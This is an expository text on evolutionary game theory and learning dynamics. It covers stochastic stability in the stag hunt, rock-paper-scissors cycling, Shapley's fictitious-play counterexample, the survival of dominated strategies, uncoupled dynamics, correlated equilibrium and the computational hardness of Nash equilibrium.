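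The results let economists keep using Nash equilibrium but changed the reason for it. They could say that people end up acting as if they had reasoned their way to an equilibrium, because more successful behaviour spreads. Grüne-Yanoff notes that evolutionary ideas, as this group used them, helped to preserve standard game theory. Economists who wanted a justification for equilibrium did not have to use a dynamic in their own work.

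The justification has the same two weaknesses as Nash's mass-action argument. It applies only if behaviour settles down, which Bomze's theorems assume rather than prove, and it offers little support when only a few firms compete. Mailath points out that copying whatever has worked makes little sense in such a small group.

Grüne-Yanoff also criticises economists for writing about "social" or "cultural" selection without explaining how strategies pass from one person to another. Some did try. Karl Schlag derived the replicator equation from a model in which people learn from others' results. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin derived an equation of the same form for one person who becomes more likely to repeat actions that have given high payoffs. These models show that learning could work like natural selection, but they don't establish that it does.

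### Explaining norms

Robert Sugden's 1986 book used the ESS to show how conventions about property and reciprocity can arise among self-interested people without anyone designing them. In his account, conventions develop through learning rather than natural selection, as people guess how others will behave and revise their guesses with experience. The account does not require one person's payoffs to be comparable with another's.

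Hawk-Dove shows how a property convention might work. Suppose people can tell who reached the resource first, and everyone plays Hawk when first and Dove when second. The first gets 2 and the second gets 0, so each person averages 1 over many meetings. A person who played Dove when first would get 1 instead of 2, and a person who played Hawk when second would get −1 instead of 0. The convention is therefore self-enforcing, and people earn twice as much as they would in a population of half Hawks and half Doves that ignored who came first.

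The opposite convention, under which the first to arrive always gives way, is just as stable. Small differences at the start determine which of the two develops. If slightly more than half of first arrivals play Hawk, second arrivals do better as Doves, which makes Hawk even better for first arrivals. Sugden argued that such conventions tend to become norms even when they favour some people arbitrarily or do not maximise total welfare.

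### Where tests of stability fell short

Economists hoped that evolutionary stability would be both simpler and stricter than the refinements. But Selten had already proved in 1980 that if players can tell which role they occupy, every ESS is a strict equilibrium, meaning that any player who changed strategy would do worse. Games with moves in sequence rarely have strict equilibria, so most of them have no ESS. If a situation never arises in equilibrium, a player who plans to act differently in it earns the same as everyone else, so selection does not eliminate that plan.

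Dynamic models could still be applied to these games, but they did not always support the equilibria that theorists considered reasonable. In 1995, John Gale, Binmore and Samuelson studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Backward induction predicts that the second player will accept any positive amount, so the first will offer almost nothing. In laboratory experiments, people offer much more.

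Suppose the proposer in an ultimatum game can offer either half of a sum of 4 or only 1. Everyone accepts half, but some responders reject the low offer. A low offer earns the proposer 3 if accepted, so on average it earns more than the certain 2 from an equal split only if fewer than a third of responders would reject it. Suppose both populations follow the replicator equation, and at the start half of the proposers make low offers and 80% of responders reject them. Low offers then earn less than equal splits and die out. Rejecting them costs responders money, so rejection also becomes less common, but this cost disappears along with the low offers. All proposers end up offering half, and about 70% of responders would still reject less. If only half of the responders reject low offers at the start, rejection falls below a third before low offers die out, and eventually all proposers make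 low offers and all responders accept them.

The fair outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium that a population can reach by learning, although backward induction rules it out. It is not asymptotically stable, because the share of responders who would reject low offers can drift without affecting anyone's payoff. If that share falls below a third, low offers become profitable. Binmore and Samuelson showed in 1996 that adding a very small, steady flow of people between strategies can make an outcome close to the fair one asymptotically stable. So the prediction may depend on influences so small that a theorist would leave them out of the model.

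Economists cannot use any of these methods to choose between the two equilibria of the stag hunt, because both are strict and asymptotically stable. Samuelson wrote in his 1997 book on equilibrium selection that economists "must do more than simply borrow techniques from biologists," and by then some had developed their own technique.

### Stochastic stability

A population at an ESS or an asymptotically stable state can recover from a single small disturbance. In 1990 Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that this was the wrong test for the long run, because real populations are disturbed all the time. Even if each disturbance is small, many will occasionally coincide and push the population out of any equilibrium. The long-run outcome then depends on how easily the population leaves each equilibrium.

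In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, Mailath and Rafael Rob used an evolutionary model to choose between equilibria in games with two strategies and a population of limited size. If 100 hunters play the stag hunt with each other, for example, each hunter plays a best response to what the others did in the previous round. Each hunter also has a small probability, called the error rate, of choosing the other strategy instead, by mistake or as an experiment.

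A population that is all-Stag or all-Hare stays that way forever unless players make errors. Errors let it get from any state to any other, though some of these moves are extremely unlikely. The share of rounds it spends in each state therefore approaches a fixed value in the long run, whatever state it started in. Kandori, Mailath and Rob worked out what happens to these shares as the error rate approaches zero. A state that still has a positive share in the limit is called stochastically stable.

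Finding such a state mainly involves counting errors. A hunter does better hunting the stag only if more than 75% of the others do too.

- In an all-Stag population, about 25 hunters have to err in the same round before the rest will switch to hare.
- In an all-Hare population, about 75 have to err before the rest will switch to stag.

If fewer hunters err, everyone returns to the old choice in the next round. There are as many ways to pick 25 hunters out of 100 as to pick 75, so the difference in likelihood comes only from the error rate. With an error rate of 10%, exactly 25 errors are 9⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) times as likely as exactly 75, and a lower error rate makes the ratio even greater. The population therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare, and all-Hare is the only stochastically stable state, even though all-Stag would pay each hunter 4 instead of 3.

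The same count of mistakes works for any two-player game with two strategies in which each strategy is the only best response to itself. It always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects the payoff-dominant one. Kandori, Mailath and Rob derived this result from players' mistakes, without assuming that players reason about one another.

In 1993 Young published a related model in which people respond to a sample of what others have done recently, and he used it to explain how conventions arise. Economists could use these models, unlike the refinements, to choose between two strict equilibria.

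Evolutionary models also make precise the idea that large groups find it harder to cooperate than small ones. Suppose that working hard gives a payoff of 8 if everyone in the team works hard and 0 otherwise, while taking it easy always gives 3. In a team of two, working hard is the better choice if more than 37.5% of the population does so. It takes fewer errors to reach this level when everyone is taking it easy than to fall below it when everyone is working hard, so everyone ends up working hard. In a team of three, both teammates must work hard, and the required share rises to 61%. Everyone then ends up taking it easy, although the payoffs are the same.

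### Waiting times, error rates and imitation

The first objection is that the wait can be extremely long. If all the hunters start out hunting stag and have an error rate of 10%, 25 or more of them will err in the same round about once in 77,000 rounds. With an error rate of 1%, this will happen about once in 10²⁷ rounds, which at one round per second is more than a billion times the age of the universe. The wait would be even longer in a larger population, and until it ends, what the hunters do depends on where they started.

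Glenn Ellison replied in 1993 that people usually deal with a few neighbours, not with an entire population. Suppose the 100 hunters stand in a circle and each plays with the two on either side. A hunter with one neighbour hunting stag and one hunting hare averages 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so prefers hare. If two adjacent hunters switch to hare by mistake, each still has a neighbour who hunts hare, so neither switches back. The hunters next to them switch in the following round, and the change spreads around the circle in about 50 rounds.

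With an error rate of 1%, two adjacent hunters err together about once in 100 rounds, so the population no longer has to wait 10²⁷ rounds. A switch back to stag hunting is still nearly impossible, because a group of stag hunters surrounded by hare hunters shrinks from both ends, where each hunter has a neighbour hunting hare. Ellison's reply works when people interact with a few neighbours in overlapping neighbourhoods, but not when they meet at random in a large population, as the other models assume.

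James Bergin and Bart Lipman raised a deeper objection in 1996. Kandori, Mailath and Rob had assumed that people err at the same rate in every state. Bergin and Lipman proved that if the rate can differ between states, then for any strict equilibrium of any game, some pattern of error rates will select it. Suppose that hare hunters err with probability *e* and that stag hunters, who are content with their higher payoff, err with probability *e*⁴. The 25 errors that undo all-Stag then have a probability of around *e*¹⁰⁰, and the 75 that undo all-Hare around *e*⁷⁵. All-Stag is therefore harder to leave, and it is the stochastically stable state even though both error rates approach zero.

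Lawrence Blume had already shown that the risk-dominant equilibrium survives if the error rate depends only on how much payoff the error loses. In the stag hunt, a hunter who errs in an all-Stag population loses 1, and one who errs in an all-Hare population loses 3. People presumably make mistakes less often when they lose more by them, which makes all-Hare even harder to leave. Mailath notes that Bergin and Lipman's result requires people to find some strategies easier to switch to than others, whatever the payoffs. This answers the claim that any equilibrium can be selected, but people might find some strategies easier to learn, perhaps because they are simpler. Theory can't rule this out, so which equilibrium survives depends on how people actually make mistakes.

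The result also depends on how people learn. In 1996 Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo studied players who meet one random opponent per round and then imitate whichever strategy earned more on average. If two of the 100 hunters try for a stag by mistake and happen to meet, they earn 4 each while everyone else earns 3, so the others copy them and abandon hare. To undo all-Stag, more than 20 hunters have to err, even if all of them happen to meet stag hunters, so the population ends up hunting stag. The opposite equilibrium is selected only because the hunters now copy success instead of calculating a best response.

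The order of the mathematical steps can also change the result. Miękisz points out that stochastic stability fixes the number of players and lets errors become rare. Fixing the error rate and letting the population grow instead gives a different result in some three-strategy games whose players interact only with neighbours.

Together, these objections show that a theory of learning cannot pick the right equilibrium from the payoffs alone. Economists can still use stochastic stability to work out which equilibrium will last under a particular learning rule and pattern of mistakes, but for most situations they did not know the rule or the pattern.

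### How far the revival went

Even in the 1990s, the busiest period for evolutionary models in economics, Mailath was cautious about using them. In 1998 he thought they gave real support to Nash equilibrium where people learn from experience, but he suspected that they were "still too stylized to be used directly in applications." He wanted economists to understand the assumptions behind equilibrium analysis, not to replace it with a dynamic model. He also feared that the field could end up like the work on equilibrium refinements, which went out of fashion after too many papers adjusted a definition to fit one example.

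Judging by the textbooks, most economists did not change their methods. Robert Gibbons's *Game Theory for Applied Economists* (1992) is organised around four kinds of equilibrium, from Nash's to versions for games with sequential moves and private information. It came out just before the main papers on stochastic stability, but later textbooks kept much the same plan. Martin Osborne's *An Introduction to Game Theory* (2004) has a chapter on evolution, but it mostly covers the ESS, which is a static test. Students can still learn a great deal of game theory without studying a rule for how behaviour changes.

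Economists who study auctions, bargaining and competition between firms also mainly look for equilibria, with good reason. They can calculate an equilibrium from the payoffs and the rules of the game, while a dynamic also requires an assumption about how people learn, and different assumptions can give opposite answers. In an auction with a few well-informed bidders, a model of rational bidders may be more realistic than one of a large population whose members copy successful strategies.

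Dynamics therefore returned to the theory of why people might play an equilibrium and which one they might play, but not to the centre of game theory. Binmore's description of evolution as the standard approach is fair if it refers to that theory, which addresses a problem most users of game theory never had to take a position on.

The research did continue. Newton (2018), in *Evolutionary Game Theory: A Renaissance*, surveys about ten years of work, mostly by researchers who received their doctorates in 2007 or later, and describes them as working "away from the spotlight". Their subjects include how culture spreads, how people choose whom to deal with, and what happens when groups make decisions together.

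Group decisions can change the outcome of the stag hunt. Two hunters who agree to switch to stag together both gain, though neither would gain by switching alone. Even if such joint decisions are uncommon, they may be far more common than errors, so they can determine the long-run outcome. Newton and his co-authors studied an organisation whose members adjust their behaviour in small groups within teams. Medium-sized teams reached the equilibrium with higher payoffs, large teams reached the safer one, and small teams could reach either, depending on the teams around them.

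Newton also rejects the aims that many economists had in the 1990s. He thinks searching for learning rules that lead to Nash equilibrium begs the question, since many games have equally simple rules that do not. Which rules people use is an empirical question, and the answer does not depend on whether the rules lead to an equilibrium. He adds that in some games no reasonable rule leads to one.

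## Proofs and simulations in which play never settles

Proofs going back to 1964 support Newton's remark that in some games no reasonable rule leads to an equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors is the easiest game to see this in, because a small change in the payoffs determines whether a population moves toward the equilibrium or away from it.

### Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes

Let a win pay *w*, a loss cost *c* and a tie pay 0, and let *R*, *P* and *S* be the shares of the population playing each sign. Then

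```
payoff to Rock      = wS − cP
payoff to Paper     = wR − cS
payoff to Scissors  = wP − cR
sum of the three    = w − c
population average  = (w − c)(RP + PS + SR)
```

Under the replicator equation, the product *RPS* grows at a proportional rate equal to the sum of the three payoffs minus three times the average, which is

```
(w − c) − 3(w − c)(RP + PS + SR)  =  ½ (w − c) [(R − P)² + (P − S)² + (S − R)²]
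```

The square bracket is positive unless the three shares are equal, so the sign of *w* − *c* determines whether the product rises or falls. The product is largest, at 1/27, when the shares are equal. If the gain from a win, *w*, exceeds the loss from a defeat, *c*, the product keeps rising and the population spirals in to one third each. If the two are equal, the product stays constant and the population circles forever. If *c* exceeds *w*, the product falls toward zero and the population spirals outward. For example, with 60% Rock and 20% each of Paper and Scissors, the product initially rises by 16% per unit of time when *w* = 2 and *c* = 1, and falls by 16% when *w* = 1 and *c* = 2.

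A population that spirals outward spends long periods at nearly all Rock, then nearly all Paper, then nearly all Scissors. While almost everyone plays Rock, the share of Scissors shrinks at rate *c*. Once Paper has taken over, Scissors recovers at rate *w*. Each period is therefore eventually *c*/*w* times as long as the one before, or twice as long if the payoff is −2 for a loss and 1 for a win.

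The average over time can hide the cycling. With equal stakes, Rock's share returns to its starting value after each circuit, so its average growth rate is zero. Rock's growth rate is proportional to *S* − *P*, so Scissors and Paper must have the same average share. The same argument for Paper shows that all three averages are one third. Someone who recorded only the averages would conclude that the population was in equilibrium. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, object that such an average describes the whole history and not the population at any particular time.

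When a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, even the averages fail to settle. With *w* = 1 and *c* = 2, the fraction of past time the population has spent on Rock keeps swinging between 1/7 and 4/7. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that the averages approach a triangle around the equilibrium, and that the best-response dynamic leads a population to cycle around the same triangle.

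Equal stakes are also a borderline case because the outcome depends on whether generations overlap. If they do not, a growth factor multiplies each share every generation. At equal stakes the average payoff is zero, so with a fixed background payoff the three factors add up to 3. Their product is then below 1 unless all three are equal, so *RPS* falls in every generation and the population spirals outward.

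Cycling is also common in other games. According to Lechon-Alonso and colleagues, a population playing a zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every strategy repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point under the replicator equation. Hofbauer and Sigmund write that when two separate populations play each other, no mixed equilibrium of any game is asymptotically stable under this equation. Simulations of a single population with four strategies can produce chaos, in which the path never repeats.

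### Shapley's cycle

Robinson's theorem guarantees that the frequencies in fictitious play converge in zero-sum games, and game theorists at first expected the same of other games. Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964), gave a counterexample with three strategies per player. van Strien and Sparrow (2011), in *Fictitious play in 3 × 3 games*, summarise it by saying that one player prefers to copy the other, who prefers to be one strategy ahead. Here is a version in which strategy 1 follows strategy 3, with the Copier's payoff listed first:

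| | Leader plays 1 | Leader plays 2 | Leader plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copier plays 1** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Copier plays 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Copier plays 3** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The only equilibrium is for both to play each strategy a third of the time, which gives each an average of 1.

Suppose both start with 1, update at the same time, and repeat their previous choice after a tie. The Leader moves to 2 at once, the Copier follows three rounds later, and the chase continues:

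| Copier, Leader | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rounds in the run** | 1 | 3 | 9 | 24 | 63 | 162 | 414 |

After 100 rounds the Copier has chosen strategy 3 63% of the time, and after 262 rounds 86%.

The runs must keep getting longer. While both play 1, strategy 1 earns the Copier 2 points a round and strategy 2 would earn 0, so strategy 1's lead grows by 2 points a round. After the Leader moves to 2, that lead shrinks by only 1 point a round. Strategy 1 was not behind when the first run began, so the second run must last at least twice as long as the first before the Copier changes. The same arithmetic applies to the Leader and to every later run. Each run therefore makes up at least half of all rounds by the time it ends, and the frequencies cannot settle.

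In every round of the cycle, one player earns 2 and the other earns 1, so neither ever earns less than the equilibrium average.

Shapley's proof works for any payoffs in which the Copier does best by matching, second best by being one behind and worst by being one ahead, and the Leader has the corresponding order. It also holds however the players break ties, whether they move together or in turn, and whether time is continuous or discrete. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, explain this by drawing an arrow between any two outcomes that differ in only one player's choice, pointing to the one that player prefers. In Shapley's game every path along the arrows leads into the same cycle of six outcomes. Berger notes that the cycle is asymptotically stable, so a small disturbance does not end it.

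But the starting point can matter. Shapley assumed that both players begin with a particular pure strategy. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) started one game of this type from random mixed strategies, and play reached the equilibrium about a third of the time.

Shapley thought that fictitious play could fail only in games that combine coordination and competition. Fictitious play converges when both players always receive the same payoff, but Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, found that it fails in certain other coordination games. Players who gradually forget the distant past and occasionally choose at random do coordinate in these games in the long run. In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, laboratory subjects playing games like Shapley's also cycled strongly, even though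 their average play was close to equilibrium.

### Dominated strategies that survive

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that many plausible learning rules do not eliminate dominated strategies. Economists who had given up on guaranteed convergence therefore could not assume that learning would achieve even this weaker result.

Their simplest example starts with rock-paper-scissors in which a loss subtracts more from a player's payoff than a win adds. They add a fourth strategy, Twin, which wins, loses and ties exactly as Scissors does, and then reduce its payoff by a small fixed amount. Scissors now always earns more than Twin, so Twin is dominated.

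Suppose that a win pays 1, a loss costs 2, and Twin earns 0.1 less than Scissors. People consider each of the other strategies from time to time and switch to a better one at a rate equal to the gain. Here is what happens when 20% play Rock, 60% Paper, 10% Scissors and 10% Twin:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff** | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Change in share, points per unit of time** | −62 | −26 | +49 | +39 |

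Players of Rock and Paper gain almost as much from switching to Twin as to Scissors, so Twin grows almost as fast. Twin players gain only 0.1 from switching to Scissors, so they switch slowly. This slow loss would eventually eliminate Twin if the population settled down, but the population keeps cycling, and Twin recovers whenever Paper is common. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that if the reduction in Twin's payoff is small enough, then from most starting points the share of the population playing this dominated strategy rises above one sixth again and again, forever. They also found numerically that dominated strategies can survive when the reduction is not small.

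To cover more rules, they replaced rock-paper-scissors with a specially designed three-strategy game in which every dynamic of a broad class cycles. The theorem applies to any dynamic that meets four conditions:

- The rates of change vary continuously with the payoffs and the population state.
- Away from equilibrium, strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow faster.
- The population rests only at Nash equilibria.
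- If an unused strategy is a best response, some people start to use it.

The replicator equation fails the last two conditions and eliminates Twin. Twin's growth rate is always 0.1 lower than that of Scissors, so the ratio of Twin to Scissors halves about every seven units of time, whatever the rest of the population does. The best-response dynamic fails the first condition because people can change direction abruptly, and it eliminates Twin because nobody switches to it.

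The rest points of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash equation are exactly the Nash equilibria, but the equation can preserve dominated strategies. The replicator equation eliminates dominated strategies but can rest at states that are not equilibria. Hofbauer and Sandholm regard this elimination as fragile. If people who usually imitate others occasionally choose a strategy by comparing payoffs directly, the four conditions can hold and a dominated strategy can survive in some game.

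The difference comes from how each rule treats rare strategies. Under imitation, few people copy a strategy that few people use. When people choose from a list of strategies, a rare one attracts about as many newcomers as a common one with the same payoff, so its share grows proportionally faster. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) showed that some reasonable imitation rules also favour either rare or common strategies, and that dominated strategies can survive under these rules too.

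Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that people who notice a strategy is dominated will presumably stop using it, but they point out that in a large, complicated game people may not know the payoffs to every strategy in every population state. Sandholm thinks the result should disappoint only those who want to use dynamics to refine equilibrium predictions.

### Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem

By 1996 Hofbauer and Jeroen Swinkels had shown that no rule can always reach an equilibrium if it always moves players toward better replies and varies continuously with the payoffs. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) dropped the assumption that players try to improve. It required only that the dynamic be uncoupled, meaning that each player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs.

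"Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium" (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no smooth uncoupled dynamic converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The result covers dynamics in which the current strategies determine the direction and speed of change, and in which small disturbances near the equilibrium die out exponentially.

One of their proofs uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players each choose Heads or Tails. Player 1 earns 1 for choosing differently from player 2, player 2 for choosing differently from player 3, and player 3 for choosing differently from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays Heads half the time.

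Suppose player 3 earns 1.1 instead of 1 for playing Heads against player 1's Tails. Player 3 is then indifferent between Heads and Tails only if player 1 plays Heads 1.1/2.1, or about 52%, of the time. In the new equilibrium, player 1 plays Heads about 52% of the time and the others still play it 50% of the time. A dynamic that always converges must be at rest there.

Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule has player 1 behave the same way in both. Player 1 therefore also stays at 52% in the original game, where this is not an equilibrium. Other values of player 3's payoff would lead to other percentages, so player 1 does not correct any small deviation from 50% while the other two are at 50%. The same holds for players 2 and 3.

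The volume of a tiny cloud of states around the original equilibrium shrinks at a rate equal to the sum of the rates at which the three players correct their own errors, and all three are zero. If every state in the cloud converged to the equilibrium at an exponential rate, the volume would have to shrink, so the equilibrium cannot be stable in the way the theorem requires. The same contradiction arises if the dynamic only has to work for games very similar to Jordan's.

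A rule that moved the players straight toward the equilibrium would always converge, but it would depend on everyone's payoffs. Uncoupled rules can also converge in special families of games, such as zero-sum games, where each player can infer the opponent's payoffs from their own.

Hart and Mas-Colell compare their theorem with Aumann and Brandenburger's work on knowledge. If all players know the strategies in use and their own payoffs, and each plays a best response, they are in equilibrium. An uncoupled dynamic uses exactly this information, but the information does not guarantee that play reaches equilibrium. In 2023 Milionis and colleagues published a further impossibility theorem.

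### Correlated equilibrium and random search

One response to the theorem is to aim for a different kind of equilibrium, such as the correlated equilibrium, which Aumann proposed in 1974. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of strategies at random, using probabilities everyone knows, and tells each player only their own part. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from their part while the others follow theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' parts are drawn independently.

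In Shapley's game, the mediator could draw each of the six outcomes in the cycle with probability 1/6. A Copier told to play 1 knows that the Leader is equally likely to play 1 or 2. Obeying gives the Copier an average payoff of 1.5, compared with 1 for playing 2 and 0.5 for playing 3. The Leader's calculation gives the same numbers, so both obey and average 1.5 each, more than the 1 they would get in the Nash equilibrium.

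Uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria without a mediator. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published one such rule in 1997, and Hart and Mas-Colell published a simple one based on regret in 2000. Each player looks back at the rounds in which they played their current action and works out how much more they would have earned on average by playing each alternative instead. They then switch to each better action with a probability proportional to this regret, and otherwise repeat their current action. If everyone does this, the observed frequencies of action combinations approach the set of correlated equilibria.

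The record of past play converges, but the players may go on changing their actions forever. Rules that meet weaker regret requirements lead only to coarse correlated equilibria, a weaker kind of equilibrium in which each player has to decide whether to obey before hearing their instruction. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues note that in some two-player games a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of dominated strategies.

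The players' shared history links their choices, as a mediator would. Hart and Mas-Colell half-seriously suggest a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which some coordination must appear in either the equilibrium concept or the dynamic.

Another response is to keep Nash equilibrium and let players use memory and chance. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in any game that has one. A player repeats an action if no one changed actions between those two rounds and the player's own action was a best response. Otherwise the player picks an action at random. Once the players have played the same equilibrium twice in a row, no one changes actions again.

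This rule is uncoupled because players check only their own payoffs. But it searches at random, so it can take very long. If ten players have two actions each and the game has one pure equilibrium, a random draw hits it with probability 1/1,024, so hitting it twice in a row takes about a million rounds. The memory is essential. According to *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026), no simple adaptive dynamic is guaranteed to reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. For mixed equilibria, Foster and Young found uncoupled rules that keep players near a Nash equilibrium most of the time, although the players leave it infinitely often.

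### How often play fails in random games

A few unusual games can disprove a claim about every game, so theorists also drew games at random to find out how often play fails to settle. In 2013 Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer simulated two-player games with many actions and random payoffs, whose players learned by reinforcing actions that had earned high payoffs. Play settled at a unique fixed point, settled at one of a great many fixed points, or became chaotic, depending on how the players learned and how much their interests conflicted.

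Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and Farmer extended this in 2019 to several learning rules, including fictitious play and the replicator equation, in games ranging from pure conflict to identical interests. They found they could predict whether these rules would converge from a much simpler process, in which the players take turns choosing a best response to the other's last action.

The simpler process can be analysed exactly. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) studies it in games whose payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, so ties do not occur. Each action then has one best response, and the players eventually either stop at a pure equilibrium or repeat a cycle.

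If the two players' payoffs are independent, the best response to an action that has not come up before is equally likely to be any of the *n* actions. Play stops if the best response is the action the responding player has just used, which has probability 1/*n*. If it is one the player used earlier, play enters a cycle. The number of earlier actions grows as play goes on, so a cycle becomes more likely. Adding the probabilities of stopping at each step gives the middle column of this table. The last column uses Karelas and colleagues' formula for how often a zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium.

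| Actions per player | Identical interests | Independent payoffs | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 100% | 88% | 67% |
| **10** | 100% | 48% | at most 0.01% |
| **50** | 100% | 23% | practically 0% |

When the players have identical interests, play always stops, because every move raises both players' payoffs. When payoffs are independent, about 63% of large games have a pure equilibrium, so in many games the players never reach an equilibrium that exists. The longest cycle in such a game typically has a length proportional to the square root of *n*.

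These percentages apply to one way of playing. In zero-sum games the frequencies of fictitious play converge even though the choices keep changing. Karelas and colleagues also report results by others showing that small changes to the process matter a great deal:

- In large games, players who move in a fixed order rarely reach a pure equilibrium, but many players who move in random order usually do if one exists.
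- With independent payoffs, players who switch to any better action, and not necessarily the best one, usually find a pure equilibrium if there is one.
- If the two players' payoffs coincide in even a small fixed proportion of outcomes and are independent in the rest, best-response play almost always reaches a pure equilibrium as the number of actions grows.

Whether play settles can also depend on where it starts. In *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, Hirota (2026) adds a fourth action to a rock-paper-scissors game in which a win pays 2, a tie 1 and a loss 0. The new action pays each player 2 if both choose it and 0 if only one does. If both players start out choosing it with probability above one half, they end up always choosing it. If both start below one third and divide the remaining probability equally among the other three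 actions, they abandon it.

Random games are a poor sample of the games that people play. In a random game, two neighbouring actions have unrelated payoffs, whereas a firm that sells 2.6 units earns almost the same as one that sells 2.7. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) notes that many games in economics have more structure than random ones. It measures how close a game is to a potential game, in which a single quantity rises whenever any player changes their action to one that pays them more. In simulations of random games with a strict pure equilibrium, learning reached such an equilibrium more often the closer the game was to a potential game.

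Cournot's two firms play a potential game. If they sell *q*₁ and *q*₂ and the price is 8 minus the total, the potential is 8(*q*₁ + *q*₂) − *q*₁² − *q*₂² − *q*₁*q*₂. If the firms start at outputs of 4 and 2 and take turns adjusting, the potential rises from 20 to 21, 21.25 and 21.31, and it reaches its maximum of 21.33 at the equilibrium. The firms cannot cycle, because the potential would have to fall for them to return to earlier outputs. Sandholm lists other potential games, such as drivers choosing between congested roads, and notes that certain models of price competition and arms races belong to another class in which play converges.

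Such games are common in economics textbooks, partly because they are easy to solve, so they may be no more representative than random games. A contest with many options and opposed interests is closer to the last column of the table. The simulations show which features of a game make cycling likely, but not how often real games have those features.

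## Computational limits of equilibrium and solution concepts built from dynamics

Learning can fail to reach an equilibrium even when each player has only three strategies. In larger games, someone who knows all the payoffs may still be unable to calculate an equilibrium in a reasonable time, a problem computer scientists began to study in the late 1990s.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

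In a two-player game, the hard part is working out which strategies the players use. The probabilities then follow from linear equations, because all the strategies that a player uses must earn the same. If each player has 3 strategies, there are 49 combinations to check. If each has 50, there are about 10³⁰. Better methods exist, but for all the known ones the time needed to find an exact equilibrium can grow exponentially with the size of the game. (Zero-sum games are much easier.)

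Computer scientists regard a problem as tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, and they call the class of such problems P. To judge how hard equilibria are to find, they use another class, PPAD, whose problems always have a solution. A puzzle illustrates why a solution must exist. One-way arrows connect some of a huge number of points, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it, and a short program gives the arrows at any point. The solver starts at a point with an arrow out but none in, and has to find another point where a line of arrows starts or ends. There must be one, because the line from the first point can't return to that point, which has no arrow in, or to any later point, which already has one. But the line may run through 2¹⁰⁰ points, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

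PPAD consists of the problems that theorists can quickly translate into this puzzle. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is in PPAD and every other problem in PPAD can be quickly translated into it. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed that year that this holds even for two-player games. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has proved that P and PPAD differ.

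Economists often defend Nash equilibrium by saying that players will eventually reach it. If players always reached an equilibrium quickly, by rules that a computer could simulate, a programmer could quickly solve any problem in PPAD by turning it into a game and simulating the players. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp et al., 2026) quotes the computer scientist Kamal Jain's version of this argument: "If your laptop can't find it, then neither can the market."

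The argument is about the worst case, so it does not apply to small games or to games whose structure makes an equilibrium easy to find. It also does not rule out extremely slow convergence. In that case players would eventually reach equilibrium, but equilibrium would not predict what they do within any realistic time.

### The long run as the meaning of a game

In *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game* (2018), Papadimitriou and Piliouras argued that the outcome of a game should be whatever the players' adjustments lead to in the long run. If a dynamic did not lead to equilibrium, they saw this as a fault in the equilibrium concept, whereas theorists had usually seen it as a fault in the dynamic.

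Their simplest example is matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin and one wins if the sides match, the other if they differ. Under the replicator equation, the players' probabilities circle the equilibrium, where each player shows each side half the time, without approaching it. A game where both players want to match has the same mixed equilibrium, but play almost never ends there unless it starts there. Papadimitriou and Piliouras count a state as an outcome if play keeps returning to it, even after a small jolt. Every state in matching pennies passes this test, as do the two pure equilibria of the second game, but its mixed equilibrium does not.

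With more strategies the paths can be chaotic, so they needed a looser idea of returning. They used one that the mathematician Charles Conley developed in the 1970s. A state is chain recurrent if play can get back to it by following the dynamic with occasional jumps, however small we require the jumps to be.

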